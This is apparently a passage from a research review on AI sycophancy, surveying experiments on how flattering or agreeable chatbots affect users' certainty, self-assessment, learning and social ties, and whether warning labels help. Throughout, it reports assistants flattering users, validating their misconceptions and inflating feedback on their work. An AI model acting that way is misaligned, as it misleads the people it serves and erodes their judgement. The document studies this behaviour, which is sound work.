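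Taken at face value, the results are stronger evidence about the effects of frankness than of flattery. The accuracy-first assistant made some people less sure, but confidence fell somewhat more often with the two flattering versions than with the default. That is the opposite of what flattery would be expected to do, and it may well be chance. In separate tests, the default model already agreed with users' stated views between 72% and 80% of the time, so making it more flattering may have had little further effect.

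Participants also rated the accuracy-first assistant lowest for respect and satisfaction, and trusted it less than the default. Its average respect rating was 3.66 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.47 for the strongly flattering version. Naveed and Fain can't say whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the assistant expressed it, because the instructions changed both tone and agreement.

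### What a study of 200 people can miss

A result that is "not significant" may mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to find one. Researchers can judge which is more likely by working out the smallest effect the study had a good chance (usually 80%) of detecting.

Naveed and Fain had about 50 people per assistant. If each person had held only one discussion, the smallest effect on confidence the study could reliably detect would have been a d of about 0.56. Each person held three discussions, which lowers this threshold, but three answers from the same person are less informative than answers from three different people. The threshold therefore lies between 0.32, if the answers were completely independent, and 0.56. The first experiment by Rathje and colleagues had around 270 people in each group and could reliably detect a d of 0.24.

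If flattery's effect on certainty is as small as Rathje and colleagues' figures suggest, Naveed and Fain would probably have missed it. Their coarse scale also made a small effect harder to detect. A rise of 4 percentage points corresponds to 0.16 points on a scale from 1 to 5, about the change expected if one participant in six moved up a single step and nobody else changed.

Comparisons of how often opinions changed were no more sensitive. Even if all the discussions were independent, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 16 percentage points or more between two assistants, such as 37% against 53%. Its results rule out the idea that a few minutes of flattery transforms most people's opinions, but they are compatible with the small shifts that Rathje and colleagues found.

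A small effect can still matter if it accumulates or occurs in very many people. A single conversation isn't enough to tell whether it accumulates, because people might instead get used to flattery and stop responding to it.

### Feedback on one's own work

Overestimation seems most likely when people ask an assistant to assess something they made, because the model tends to give more positive feedback when users say the work is theirs. Naveed and Fain compared its feedback on the same arguments, mathematical work and poems with and without a remark from the user. Where the two versions of the feedback differed in tone, the default model was more positive in 79.5% of cases after the user said "I wrote" the work, and in 94.7% after "I really like" it. A model that ignored such remarks would be at about 50%. With the accuracy-first instructions, the figures were 64.4% and 65.2%, so even that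 version tended to be more positive when users said they wrote or liked the work.

In Naveed and Fain's second user study, 198 people wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They wrote a first draft alone, asked one of the four assistants for feedback at least twice, and revised the draft. The assistants were not allowed to rewrite anything. An AI grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, then scored the drafts from 0 to 5 without knowing which assistant had given the feedback.

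The emails improved by about 0.3 points on average, and their final quality was practically the same for all four assistants. People who got accuracy-first feedback added 14.7 words to their drafts, compared with 6.7 for those with the mildly flattering assistant, but the extra revision did not detectably improve quality. Many participants may have had little to learn, since 64% rated their English writing as advanced and the task was easy.

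These results are reassuring about the quality of the emails, but they don't show how good the writers thought their emails were. A writer could improve an email and still come to overrate it. The study could have tested whether flattery had this effect by asking participants to guess their grade before and after the feedback.

### Novices whose mistakes went uncorrected

Flattery does more measurable damage when the user is wrong and needs to be told. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students with basic knowledge of machine learning to find out why two models performed badly. One model was supposed to identify people with high incomes, and the other to classify wines by quality. The researchers had planted four errors in each.

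In one planted error, the income data contained ten times as many examples of one group as of the other. A program that put everyone in the larger group would be right about 91% of the time but would never identify a member of the smaller one. A novice who looked only at overall accuracy could easily conclude that the program worked, and an assistant that agreed with him would leave him with that belief.

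Each student used two chatbots based on GPT-4.1, one per task. A separate AI model, which could see the solutions, identified any misconceptions in a student's message and passed them to the chatbot. One chatbot validated the misconceptions and the other corrected them. The researchers designed the two to behave alike when the student had made no mistake. They varied only agreement and added no praise to either chatbot, so the experiment is about factual sycophancy.

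With the agreeable chatbot, students corrected fewer of their misconceptions, as measured by true-or-false quizzes before and after the task, and their models performed significantly worse. They relied on the two chatbots about equally often, but Bo and colleagues classed 47.4% of interactions with the agreeable one as unhelpful over-reliance, compared with 3% for the corrective one. Students nevertheless rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference.

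Twenty-four people is a very small sample, although having everyone use both chatbots removes some of the noise from differences between people. The agreeable chatbot was also an extreme case, since it received a list of the student's errors and endorsed them. When misconceptions were pointed out to GPT-4.1, it tended to correct them without being told to, so an ordinary assistant would probably do less harm in this situation. However, ordinary assistants don't get such a list and may fail to spot the misconception.

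The experiment shows that agreement can leave false beliefs in place and make people worse at a task. It doesn't quite show overprecision, which is being too sure that one is right, because it measured errors. Someone who remains sure of a false belief is too sure, but a student can also give a wrong quiz answer while doubting it, so overconfidence is an inference from the errors.

### Overconfidence without flattery

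Using AI can also distort people's self-assessment without flattery. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues express this idea in the title of their paper in *Computers in Human Behavior*, "AI makes you smarter but none the wiser". Its subtitle refers to a "disconnect between performance and metacognition", which is people's awareness of their own thinking, including how well they are doing at a task. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), which cites the paper, uses the term "metacognitive decoupling" in its title.

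Suppose a woman can solve 12 of 20 problems alone and would guess that she solved 12. With an assistant, she solves 15 and guesses 18. The assistant has helped her, but her estimate has risen by twice as much as her score. This can happen even if the assistant never compliments her. Its answers are fluent and sound confident, and someone who could not have solved a problem alone will find it hard to notice when the assistant gets it wrong. She may also count its work as partly her own.

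To isolate the effect of flattery, a study has to compare a flattering assistant with another that gives the same help. Comparing it with no assistant would mix the effect of flattery with the effects of everything else AI does. The studies by Bo and colleagues and by Naveed and Fain avoid this problem by comparing assistants with each other, though the agreeable chatbot in the debugging task also gave worse help. The control group in the study by Rathje and colleagues also talked to an AI, but only about pets. The control group in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* had no chat, so only the further rise in certainty with the more sycophantic version is evidence about flattery.

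AI use does not always inflate people's estimates of their own performance. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) asked 704 people in five groups to predict their score on a test scored out of six, and every group underestimated itself. People who worked without AI guessed 0.93 points too low, and those who used an AI assistant in the ordinary way guessed 0.53 points too low. Three other groups used AI along with measures such as feedback on their own thinking, and their guesses were 0.55 to 0.68 points too low. These differences were not significant (p = 0.219), and people's confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones about equally well in every group.

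If the 0.4-point difference between working with and without AI is real, AI users judged their performance slightly more favourably, and this made them more accurate. Moore and Healy's theory helps explain this, because people tend to underestimate their scores when a test is easier than they expected. The same boost to self-estimates could make people more accurate on an easy test and less accurate on a hard one, so a study that reports only whether flattered people overestimated themselves would partly measure the difficulty of the questions.

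### How well the evidence supports each kind

The evidence is strongest for overprecision, or excessive certainty that one is right. Flattering chatbots made people more certain of their political opinions, which fits the earlier results from the decision tasks and the number-rule puzzle. The most plausible cause in the political and number-rule experiments is one-sided evidence, so praise may have little to do with these results. An assistant could therefore make someone too certain without complimenting them, and removing compliments would not fix the problem.

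The trait ratings that Rathje and colleagues collected are direct evidence on overplacement, but they come from a single preprint and concern general traits. People might respond differently if they had to say how their essay ranked in a class and expected to learn its actual rank.

The idea that AI flattery makes people overestimate themselves is so far mostly an inference, because none of these experiments gave people flattering feedback on their own work and then compared their estimated score with their real one. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a theoretical paper on how users respond to sycophancy, warns that repeated flattery "can lead to overconfidence and unrealistic self-assessments". This is plausible, since models give much more favourable feedback on work that users say they wrote. But people told that their mediocre poem is brilliant may be pleased without believing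 it, and whether they believe it depends partly on whether they recognise the flattery.

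## Whether users notice the flattery, and whether noticing protects them

People can easily tell a flattering chatbot from a critical one when they read someone else's conversation, but in their own conversations they may mistake a flattering chatbot for an objective one. Experiments on flattery have hardly tested whether users notice that the chatbot has changed them. The evidence that noticing protects people is also weak. In a large experiment, warning labels made users trust a flattering chatbot slightly less but did not reliably change how they judged their own conduct.

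### Flattery in other people's conversations

Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, developed a questionnaire for rating how sycophantic a chatbot is. In three studies, 877 people each read one conversation between a user and a chatbot and said how far they agreed with a series of statements about the chatbot. The final questionnaire has eight statements, which cover three aspects of sycophancy:

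- uncritical agreement, such as supporting the user's viewpoint and never questioning the assumptions behind it;
- obsequiousness, such as excessive flattery and eagerness to please;
- excitement, such as enthusiasm about the conversation.

In the second study, the chatbots had instructions either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user's view of a moral or personal matter. On a scale from 1 to 5, readers gave the flattering chatbots an average of 4.09 and the challenging ones 2.70. The difference was very large (Cohen's d = 2.32). If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 99% of the flattering chatbots' ratings were above the challenging chatbots' average. In the third study, with new readers and new conversations, d was 1.57.

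Readers did this without comparing two chatbots side by side, but the test was easy in other ways. The chatbots had opposite instructions, whereas most ordinary assistants fall somewhere in between. Readers also knew what to look for from statements such as "Showed excessive flattery", and they had no stake in the conversation because the chatbot was flattering someone else.

In the questionnaire, readers who found a chatbot more obsequious trusted it less, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 in the last two studies. But uncritical agreement had practically no correlation with trust (−0.01 and 0.02), and excitement was associated with slightly higher trust. A developer could therefore make an assistant more trusted but no more honest by removing the compliments and keeping the agreement. This matters because the political and number-rule experiments suggest that one-sided evidence increases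 overconfidence more than compliments do.

### How users catch it in their own conversations

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied how people describe noticing flattery in practice. They searched r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum, for 73 terms related to sycophancy, and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Users reported four main ways of catching it:

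- They noticed stock praise, such as replies that opened with "Beautiful" or "Perfect".
- They tested the assistant on things they already knew. One user, who was building a startup, proposed deliberately weak business ideas and found that the assistant supported them all.
- They compared its answers with other AI models, search engines or books.
- They rephrased a question and saw the assistant contradict itself.

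Stock praise is the easiest sign to spot, but an assistant can agree with everything a user says without praising them. Testing it on questions whose answers the user already knows shows whether it flatters in general, but not whether a particular piece of advice is flattery. A second AI model may flatter the user too, so its agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Rephrasing a question and comparing the answers is the check closest to the method of Li and colleagues, who gave models the same story from two points of view. This can reveal flattery even when the user doesn't know the right answer, although the answers may also differ by chance.

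Users' impressions can also be wrong. One commenter remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as overly agreeable. If the commenter meant 2025, this is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account that it withdrew an April update for flattering people.

Some users who recognised the flattery told the assistant to challenge them, moved to a competitor or stopped discussing personal matters with it. Others valued the affirmation, especially during a mental health crisis or after an abusive relationship. One user had learned to skip the compliments and read the content of a reply, but this only helps if the content isn't slanted too.

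Users can also notice flattery too late. Another user was sure that a project would succeed, then concluded that this confidence rested on flattery, lost all motivation and gave up the project. That reaction may have been as mistaken as the earlier confidence. Flatterers praise good work too, so discovering that the praise was unreliable is no reason to think the work is bad.

Noshin and colleagues searched for words about flattery, so most of the people in their data had noticed it. The study is a good catalogue of methods, but it can't show what share of users notice flattery.

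### Why a flattering assistant can seem objective

Users can see that an assistant agrees with them without thinking that the agreement is undeserved. This may explain why participants in the political experiments considered their flattering chatbots unbiased, even though the flattery is obvious to outside readers. Agreement itself is not hard to see, since Ibrahim and colleagues used participants' perceptions to check that each assistant behaved as intended in their experiments on conflicts and personal advice.

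Agreement only looks like flattery to someone who suspects the user might be wrong. A man who believes he treated his sister fairly will hear "you were right" as a correct answer. If he thought the agreement was undeserved, he would already have the doubts that flattery is supposed to remove. A reader with no stake in the quarrel can more easily ask whether the assistant would also have told the sister that she was right.

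People also find it hard to judge an assistant when they have nothing to compare it with. In Naveed and Fain's studies, each participant used only one version of the assistant, and those who used the strongly flattering version did not rate it significantly differently for respect, trust or satisfaction than others rated the default. The tasks, discussing policy and improving emails, also gave participants little chance to catch the assistant in a factual error.

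Comparing chatbots may not be enough for users to notice flattery. In the debugging experiment by Bo and colleagues, most students noticed no difference between the agreeable and the corrective chatbot, although they had used both. To notice one, they would have had to recognise the mistakes the agreeable chatbot left uncorrected.

Flattery may be harder to notice when the manner is matter-of-fact than when it is gushing. Noshin and colleagues cite experiments in which agreement lowered trust when paired with a very friendly manner, because people found the combination inauthentic. Outside readers likewise placed little trust in obsequious chatbots.

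No study described here asked users and outside readers to rate the same conversation with the same questions. Such a study would show how much of the difference between the two groups comes from being the person flattered, and how much comes from the extreme chatbots and pointed questions used in the studies of outside readers.

### Asking people whether an AI influenced them

The best evidence that people can miss an AI's effect on their opinions comes from writing assistants. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help, while others had an assistant that suggested text supporting one side. Those with an assistant were more likely to argue for the side it favoured, and in a survey afterwards their own opinions leaned the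 same way. Many did not notice that the suggestions were slanted.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results from two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, but most participants were unaware of its bias and its influence on them. Warning them about the bias before or after the writing task did not reduce the shift.

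Some of the participants described as unaware of the assistant's influence may not have been influenced, because the shift in views is an average over the group. If a third of participants changed their minds and the rest did not, two thirds could truthfully say that the assistant had not influenced them.

Slanted suggestions also differ from flattery. The writing assistant promoted a fixed position regardless of what the writer believed, while a flattering assistant supports whatever the user already believes. Someone who disagrees with a slanted suggestion therefore has a reason to examine it that a flattered user lacks. Writers may also persuade themselves by putting a suggestion in their own post, which doesn't happen when a user only reads praise. The writing studies show that people can miss an AI's influence, but they don't show that people miss the influence of flattery.

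Slant and flattery can also occur together. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a paper on persuasion in spoken conversations, raises the possibility that a model could sound agreeable while arguing for positions that challenge the user's beliefs, "exerting influence that is not recognized as such". Its agreeable manner would distract the user from what it is arguing for.

None of the main flattery experiments appears to have asked participants how much the assistant had changed their views. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the assistant's respectfulness and trustworthiness and their own satisfaction. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* measured trust, objectivity, the quality of the replies and feeling understood, but not how influenced participants felt. The claim that users fail to notice what flattery does to them is plausible, but the evidence for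 it is indirect.

### Why introspection is a poor guide

The classic explanation of why people misjudge what influences them comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% chose the one on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when the researchers suggested it.

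Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe the causes of their judgements. When asked for a reason, people give one that would plausibly explain the judgement, such as the quality of the fabric when judging clothes. In one of their experiments, students who saw a teacher behave warmly found his looks, mannerisms and accent more appealing than students who saw him behave coldly. The students generally denied that liking or disliking him had affected these ratings.

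A flattered user could make the same mistake. Even if a compliment from a computer program made the park visitor confident, he might credit the missing bins, because they are a sensible reason for confidence and the compliment isn't.

Critics of Nisbett and Wilson have objected that the shoppers lacked the information to answer correctly, because each made one choice and the researchers could see the effect of position only by comparing many shoppers. This objection weakens the claim that people have little access to their own thinking, but it doesn't make self-reports about flattery any more reliable. A user may correctly remember becoming surer during the chat and still be unable to tell how much of the change was due to flattery.

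Besides lacking this information, users are subject to a bias called the third-person effect. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named it in 1983 after observing that people expect persuasive messages to affect others more than themselves. Some of the comments collected by Noshin and colleagues fit this pattern, such as warnings that isolated people might become attached to ChatGPT's praise, or that it had convinced other people they were geniuses. These warnings may be accurate, and some commenters did describe becoming dependent themselves. But if nearly everyone thinks flattery works mainly on other people, many of them must be wrong.

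### Four versions of the same chat

A warning could tell users about flattery they are unlikely to notice themselves. Lujain Ibrahim, Myra Cheng and colleagues tested this idea in a preregistered study, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They recruited 2,800 people and analyzed data from 2,610. Each participant used the same kind of flattering assistant as in Cheng and colleagues' live chats to discuss a real conflict.

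The four groups differed only in the banner above the chat, which stayed visible throughout:

- The control group saw no banner.
- The basic label said, "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The sycophancy label identified the chatbot as AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The impact label repeated the sycophancy warning and added that such behaviour had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

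Participants then rated the assistant, how right they had been in the conflict, and whether they should make amends. The table shows how each label changed these ratings compared with no banner, measured as Cohen's d. It includes 95% confidence intervals for the two judgements about the conflict.

| Rating | Basic label | Sycophancy label | Impact label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | Not significant | −0.18 | −0.16 |
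| Performance trust | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Quality of the replies | Not significant | Not significant | −0.14 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Not significant | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to make amends | +0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | +0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

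The basic label had no detectable effect on any outcome. This fits the earlier experiment, in which flattery affected people about equally whether they thought it came from a person or an AI. The two warnings lowered trust and perceived objectivity, but only slightly. A d of −0.18 means that about 57% of warned participants would trust the assistant less than the average unwarned participant did, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

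None of the labels significantly changed how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues conclude that warnings change what people think of the assistant without reducing its influence, and so may give "a false sense of protection".

That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the data support. The sycophancy and impact labels lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11, which was significant, and feeling in the right by 0.08 and 0.09, which was not. Effects this close in size can fall on either side of the significance threshold without really differing, so the warnings may have had a similar, very small effect on both measures.

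The researchers decided in advance that an effect below 0.15 would be too small to matter, so they would conclude that a label had no meaningful benefit only if its whole interval stayed below that value. The basic and impact labels clearly met this standard for making amends. For feeling in the right, the intervals for the sycophancy and impact labels include reductions of up to 0.19 or 0.20. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that such labels don't help much, but it can't exclude a small benefit.

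Every participant talked to the flattering assistant, so the experiment also can't show how much the flattery influenced them. If they would have felt almost as sure they were right after a neutral conversation, even a perfect warning label could have changed little.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* compares its findings with Marvel and Ju's *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026), in which warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI caused in political discussions. If that result holds up, labels can fail even when people aren't defending their own behaviour. The result also fits the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, where warnings failed too, although the assistants in those experiments were slanted rather than flattering.

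### Why a warning might fail

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that a warning affects people's considered opinion of the assistant, while flattery may influence them by making them feel understood and cared for. Neither of the two fuller warnings reduced that feeling. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the experiment did not test whether the feeling caused people's judgements.

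They also suggest that people may not think a general warning applies to them, especially if they believe flattery works mainly on others. The banner's wording made the warning easy to dismiss, because a participant could accept that the chatbot agrees with people "even when you are wrong", decide that he was right, and see no reason to discount its reply.

Their third suggestion is that a label may give users a false sense of understanding the system and make them rely on it more. This fits the results less well, because participants who saw the fuller warnings trusted the assistant less and were less inclined to use it again.

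Another possibility is that participants learned too little from the banner. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, the user who resisted flattery knew exactly how the chatbot chose its replies and could compare that strategy with many rounds of conversation. A warning that the assistant "may" agree doesn't tell users how often it does so or which parts of a reply to ignore. An argument can also remain convincing, sometimes rightly, after someone learns that its source is biased.

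A more specific warning might do better, for example one that appears when a reply leaves out the other person's side. This may be technically possible. When Rehani and colleagues had three AI models rate 838 conversations, all three separated the flattering chatbots from the challenging ones more sharply than human readers had (d between 4.47 and 5.09). But those chatbots had extreme instructions, and users might not act on a warning even if it were accurate.

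### Praise that people know is insincere

Older experiments give some reason to doubt that recognising flattery is enough to protect people from it. In *Silicon Sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people worked with a computer on a guessing game. One group received praise that they believed was a sincere assessment of their contributions. A second group received praise after learning that it had nothing to do with the quality of their work. A third received only generic feedback.

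The second group felt better, rated their own performance higher and liked the computer more than the generic-feedback group did. Their responses were similar to those of people who thought the praise was sincere. The higher performance ratings suggest that praise people know to be empty can still affect self-assessment.

However, the groups had only about 14 people each. A study that small can reliably detect a difference only if d is above 1, so its significant results are likely to overstate the true effects. Sincere and insincere praise had similar effects, but this is weak evidence that they work equally well, since the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The computer in 1997 was also much less convincing than a modern assistant, so people today could be either less or more vulnerable.

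Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta (2010) studied a different outcome in *Insincere Flattery Actually Works*. Participants read a clothing store's advertisement that complimented their sense of style. The compliment was obviously insincere, since the store did not know its readers and wanted to sell them clothes. Participants discounted the compliment when they had time to think, but their automatic reactions to the store remained more favourable. These reactions predicted later responses to the store better than participants' considered opinions did.

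Chan and Sengupta describe this as two coexisting attitudes. Someone can sincerely dismiss praise as flattery and still act on the first pleasant impression. The warning labels may have changed only the considered opinion. But Chan and Sengupta measured attitudes towards the flatterer, while the main concern with AI is what users come to think of themselves. A person might like a store for praising his taste without believing his taste is any better.

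Insincere praise is also easier to correct for than unwarranted agreement. Users can discount a compliment just by knowing that the assistant compliments everyone. One-sided advice is harder to discount because they have to work out what the assistant left out, which may be the very thing they don't know.

### Changing the replies instead

Changing an assistant's replies has affected people's judgements much more than adding a warning. In the live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, whether the assistant flattered or criticised people changed how right they felt by about 0.6 standard deviations (d), compared with 0.09 for the impact label.

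This comparison exaggerates what an honest assistant would achieve, because the critical assistant condemned everyone. The debugging task and the number-rule puzzle had known answers, so they show more clearly that better replies can help.

Developers can change replies without retraining a model. In the UK AI Security Institute study *Ask don't tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues had models turn users' statements into questions before answering. The question "Was it right to leave early?" reveals less about the answer the user hopes for than the statement "I was right to leave early." Rewording statements this way reduced sycophancy more than instructing the models not to be sycophantic. But the researchers measured the models' replies, and whether the rewording helps users judge themselves more accurately remains to be tested.

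Users can try the same method. One person in Noshin and colleagues' data recommended asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas without mentioning a suspected allergy, so that the question wouldn't reveal which answer the user wanted. Hiding relevant symptoms would be a bad idea in a real medical consultation, but the method works for questions that don't depend on personal details. Anthropic also advises users to word questions neutrally, check other sources, start a new conversation and talk to someone they trust. Users have to suspect flattery before they take these steps, whereas changing the assistant's default behaviour also protects people who don't notice it.

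Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggest that assistants could present several perspectives, or hold off on validation until they have asked questions that help users think through a conflict. Both ideas address the one-sided content of the replies, which a banner leaves unchanged. Their experiment tested neither idea.

Efforts to reduce sycophancy may also make an assistant ignore good reasons to change its answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing users' influence without preserving a model's ability to respond to such reasons can make it less reliable. Its experiments on steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it is running, are preliminary, but the warning applies to any remedy judged by how rarely a model changes its answer.

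People may also reject an honest assistant if it seems disrespectful, as Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first version did to some participants. An assistant can avoid this by showing that it has listened before it disagrees. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes rewriting human replies with H.E.A.R., a method for discussing disagreements that includes acknowledging the other person's view and putting points positively. Measures of social sycophancy then flagged almost every rewritten reply as validating or more positive. Some of that increase may reflect good listening rather than giving in to the user's view. Training a model only to lower its sycophancy score could therefore remove the courtesy that makes a correction easier to accept.

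## What repeated use does over weeks and months

Most experiments on flattery measure people after a single conversation, but many users talk to an assistant several times a week. In a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, repeated flattery slightly changed how people felt about their friends and family but did not detectably change how highly they rated themselves. Records of real use contain far more serious cases, but it isn't possible to tell from them how much flattery contributed.

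### Growth, renewal and habituation

Suppose one flattering conversation makes people 0.2 points surer of themselves than a neutral one would. The effect of twelve such conversations depends on how much of each increase is left when the next one starts. The table shows the total increase, in points, if every conversation adds another 0.2.

| Share left by the next conversation | After 1 conversation | After 4 | After 12 |
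|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Half | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.44 |
| All | 0.20 | 0.80 | 2.40 |

In the first row, the effect stays constant because each conversation only restores what has worn off. In the last row, it keeps growing, and in the rows between, it grows for a while and then levels off. People might also get used to praise (habituation), in which case each conversation would add less than the one before and the effect would shrink.

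To tell these patterns apart, researchers have to randomly assign people to a flattering or a neutral assistant and question them repeatedly. Ratings taken just before a conversation show how much of the effect remains from earlier ones, and ratings taken just after it also include the increase from that conversation. A survey some weeks after the last conversation would show whether any of the effect lasts.

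The control group has to answer the same questions on the same schedule, because people's answers can drift when they take a survey repeatedly. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a week-long study of daily chatbot conversations, loneliness also fell in the control group. Without that group, the whole improvement would have looked like the chatbot's effect.

### The kind of support flattery provides

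Ibrahim and colleagues began with three shorter studies on what people want from an adviser. In the first, 228 people described a personal situation and rated how important different kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI. They wanted emotional support (d = 0.77) and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64) much more from people than from AI. They had no clear preference about where practical information came from.

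In the second study, participants rated the flattering assistant higher than a neutral one for emotional support (d = 0.54) and for recognising their strengths, the kinds of support people mainly want from each other. They rated it no higher for information.

The third study tested whether this affects how people approach a friend afterwards. After discussing a problem with one of the two assistants, 592 people imagined talking about it with someone they would normally confide in. Those who had used the flattering assistant expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). Both effects are small, and nobody checked whether the conversations with friends took place or how they went.

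### Three weeks of personal advice

For the main trial, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to a group without an assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks, each with at least seven turns. They chose from 16 topics, all about something they had done or were considering that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers picked these topics because undeserved approval of such choices could do harm.

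The table compares the flattering assistant with the neutral one.

| Outcome | Difference | Cohen's d | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the AI as advisers | Weaker | 0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-world social contact | Lower | 0.20 | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | None detected | −0.03 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | None detected | −0.08 | No |
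| Intellectual humility | None detected | 0.01 | No |
| Self-rating against the average person | None detected | 0.06 | No |
| Self-rating against people in one's own life | Slightly higher | 0.11 | No (p = 0.08) |

Participants still preferred to take personal problems to people close to them, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used the flattering assistant. That group's average satisfaction with their social contacts was 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Both groups were fairly satisfied on average, so the difference doesn't mean that flattery made anyone's social life bad. The researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, which makes it weaker evidence than a main outcome.

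Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people became less satisfied because the assistant set a standard their friends found hard to match. Participants in the neutral group felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the flattering group. This narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers randomly assigned only the assistant, not how well understood people felt, so something else that flattery changed could have affected both ratings.

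The trial provides no evidence that three weeks of flattery makes people think much better of themselves. The p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly −0.10 to 0.12 for intellectual humility and −0.05 to 0.17 for self-ratings against the average person, so a moderate effect on either is unlikely. By contrast, Rathje and colleagues found inflated self-ratings straight after one political conversation. That effect may fade quickly or depend on the topic. The slightly higher self-ratings against people in participants' own lives could be chance but are worth testing again, because people in a quarrel compare themselves with a particular person rather than the average one.

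### Did the effects grow?

Most of the effects in the trial did not grow. The change in whom people would ask for advice appeared early and persisted through all three weeks. Participants' mood and certainty after each conversation stayed level or fell slightly, and those with the flattering assistant were never clearly more certain than those with the neutral one. We would expect this pattern if each conversation mostly renewed a small effect.

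The exception was feeling understood by the AI, which rose over the three weeks with both the neutral and the flattering assistant, and faster with the flattering one. The researchers reset the chat history after every conversation, so the change must have come from the participants and not from the assistant learning more about them. They may have become more comfortable confiding in it or better at explaining themselves. An assistant that remembers its users might increase the feeling further, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results suggest that personal information can also make a model more agreeable.

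The trial was a weak test of whether people grow more certain with repeated use, because participants probably moved from one topic to another and had little opportunity to become surer of any one belief. Someone who discusses the same quarrel or the same theory every evening might respond differently. The trial also lasted only three weeks, with the final survey at the end, so we don't know what happens after months of use or after people stop.

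The effects were not concentrated in people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice. This suggests that repeated flattery can slightly affect ordinary users as well as isolated ones. But the researchers paid participants to have a fixed number of conversations, so some may have used the assistant more or less than they would in real life, where people choose how much to use one. When participants in the team's other study could choose between assistants, most chose the flattering one.

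### Learning a bias from a machine

Growth does appear in a different kind of experiment, where people repeatedly see a biased algorithm's judgements. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. The right answer was "sad" half the time, but the first 50 participants chose it 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their answers exaggerated this bias and chose "sad" 65% of the time.

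New participants then did the task with that model. On each of 300 trials they gave their own answer, saw the model's, and could change theirs. The main measure was their first answer, because they gave it before seeing the model's answer to the same faces. Participants chose "sad" in 50.7% of first answers in the first block of trials and 61.4% in the last. People who saw other humans' answers, and knew they came from humans, showed no such increase.

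Both the model's answers and the AI label contributed to the rise in participants' "sad" answers. When participants believed the model's answers came from a person, their "sad" answers rose only to 55.3% by the last block. When they saw human answers labelled as AI, the figure was 54.6%. A bias can therefore spread faster if people think it comes from a machine, perhaps because they expect a machine to be better at such tasks.

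Glickman and Sharot also tested whether people noticed the influence. In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right, alongside three algorithms. One was always accurate, one overestimated by about 25 percentage points on average, and one made random errors. The accurate algorithm made people's own estimates more accurate, and the biased one made them more biased. These two effects were equally large by the researchers' measures. But participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them considerably more than the biased one (d = 0.57), and they rated the biased algorithm's influence about the same as the random one's.

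Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring both an AI's effect and people's own estimate of it. In it, participants underestimated the biased algorithm's influence relative to the accurate one's. The ratings don't establish Glickman and Sharot's stronger claim that participants were "unaware" of the strong effect. Participants reported some influence, and the researchers could compare changes in accuracy with changes in bias only after putting them on a common scale.

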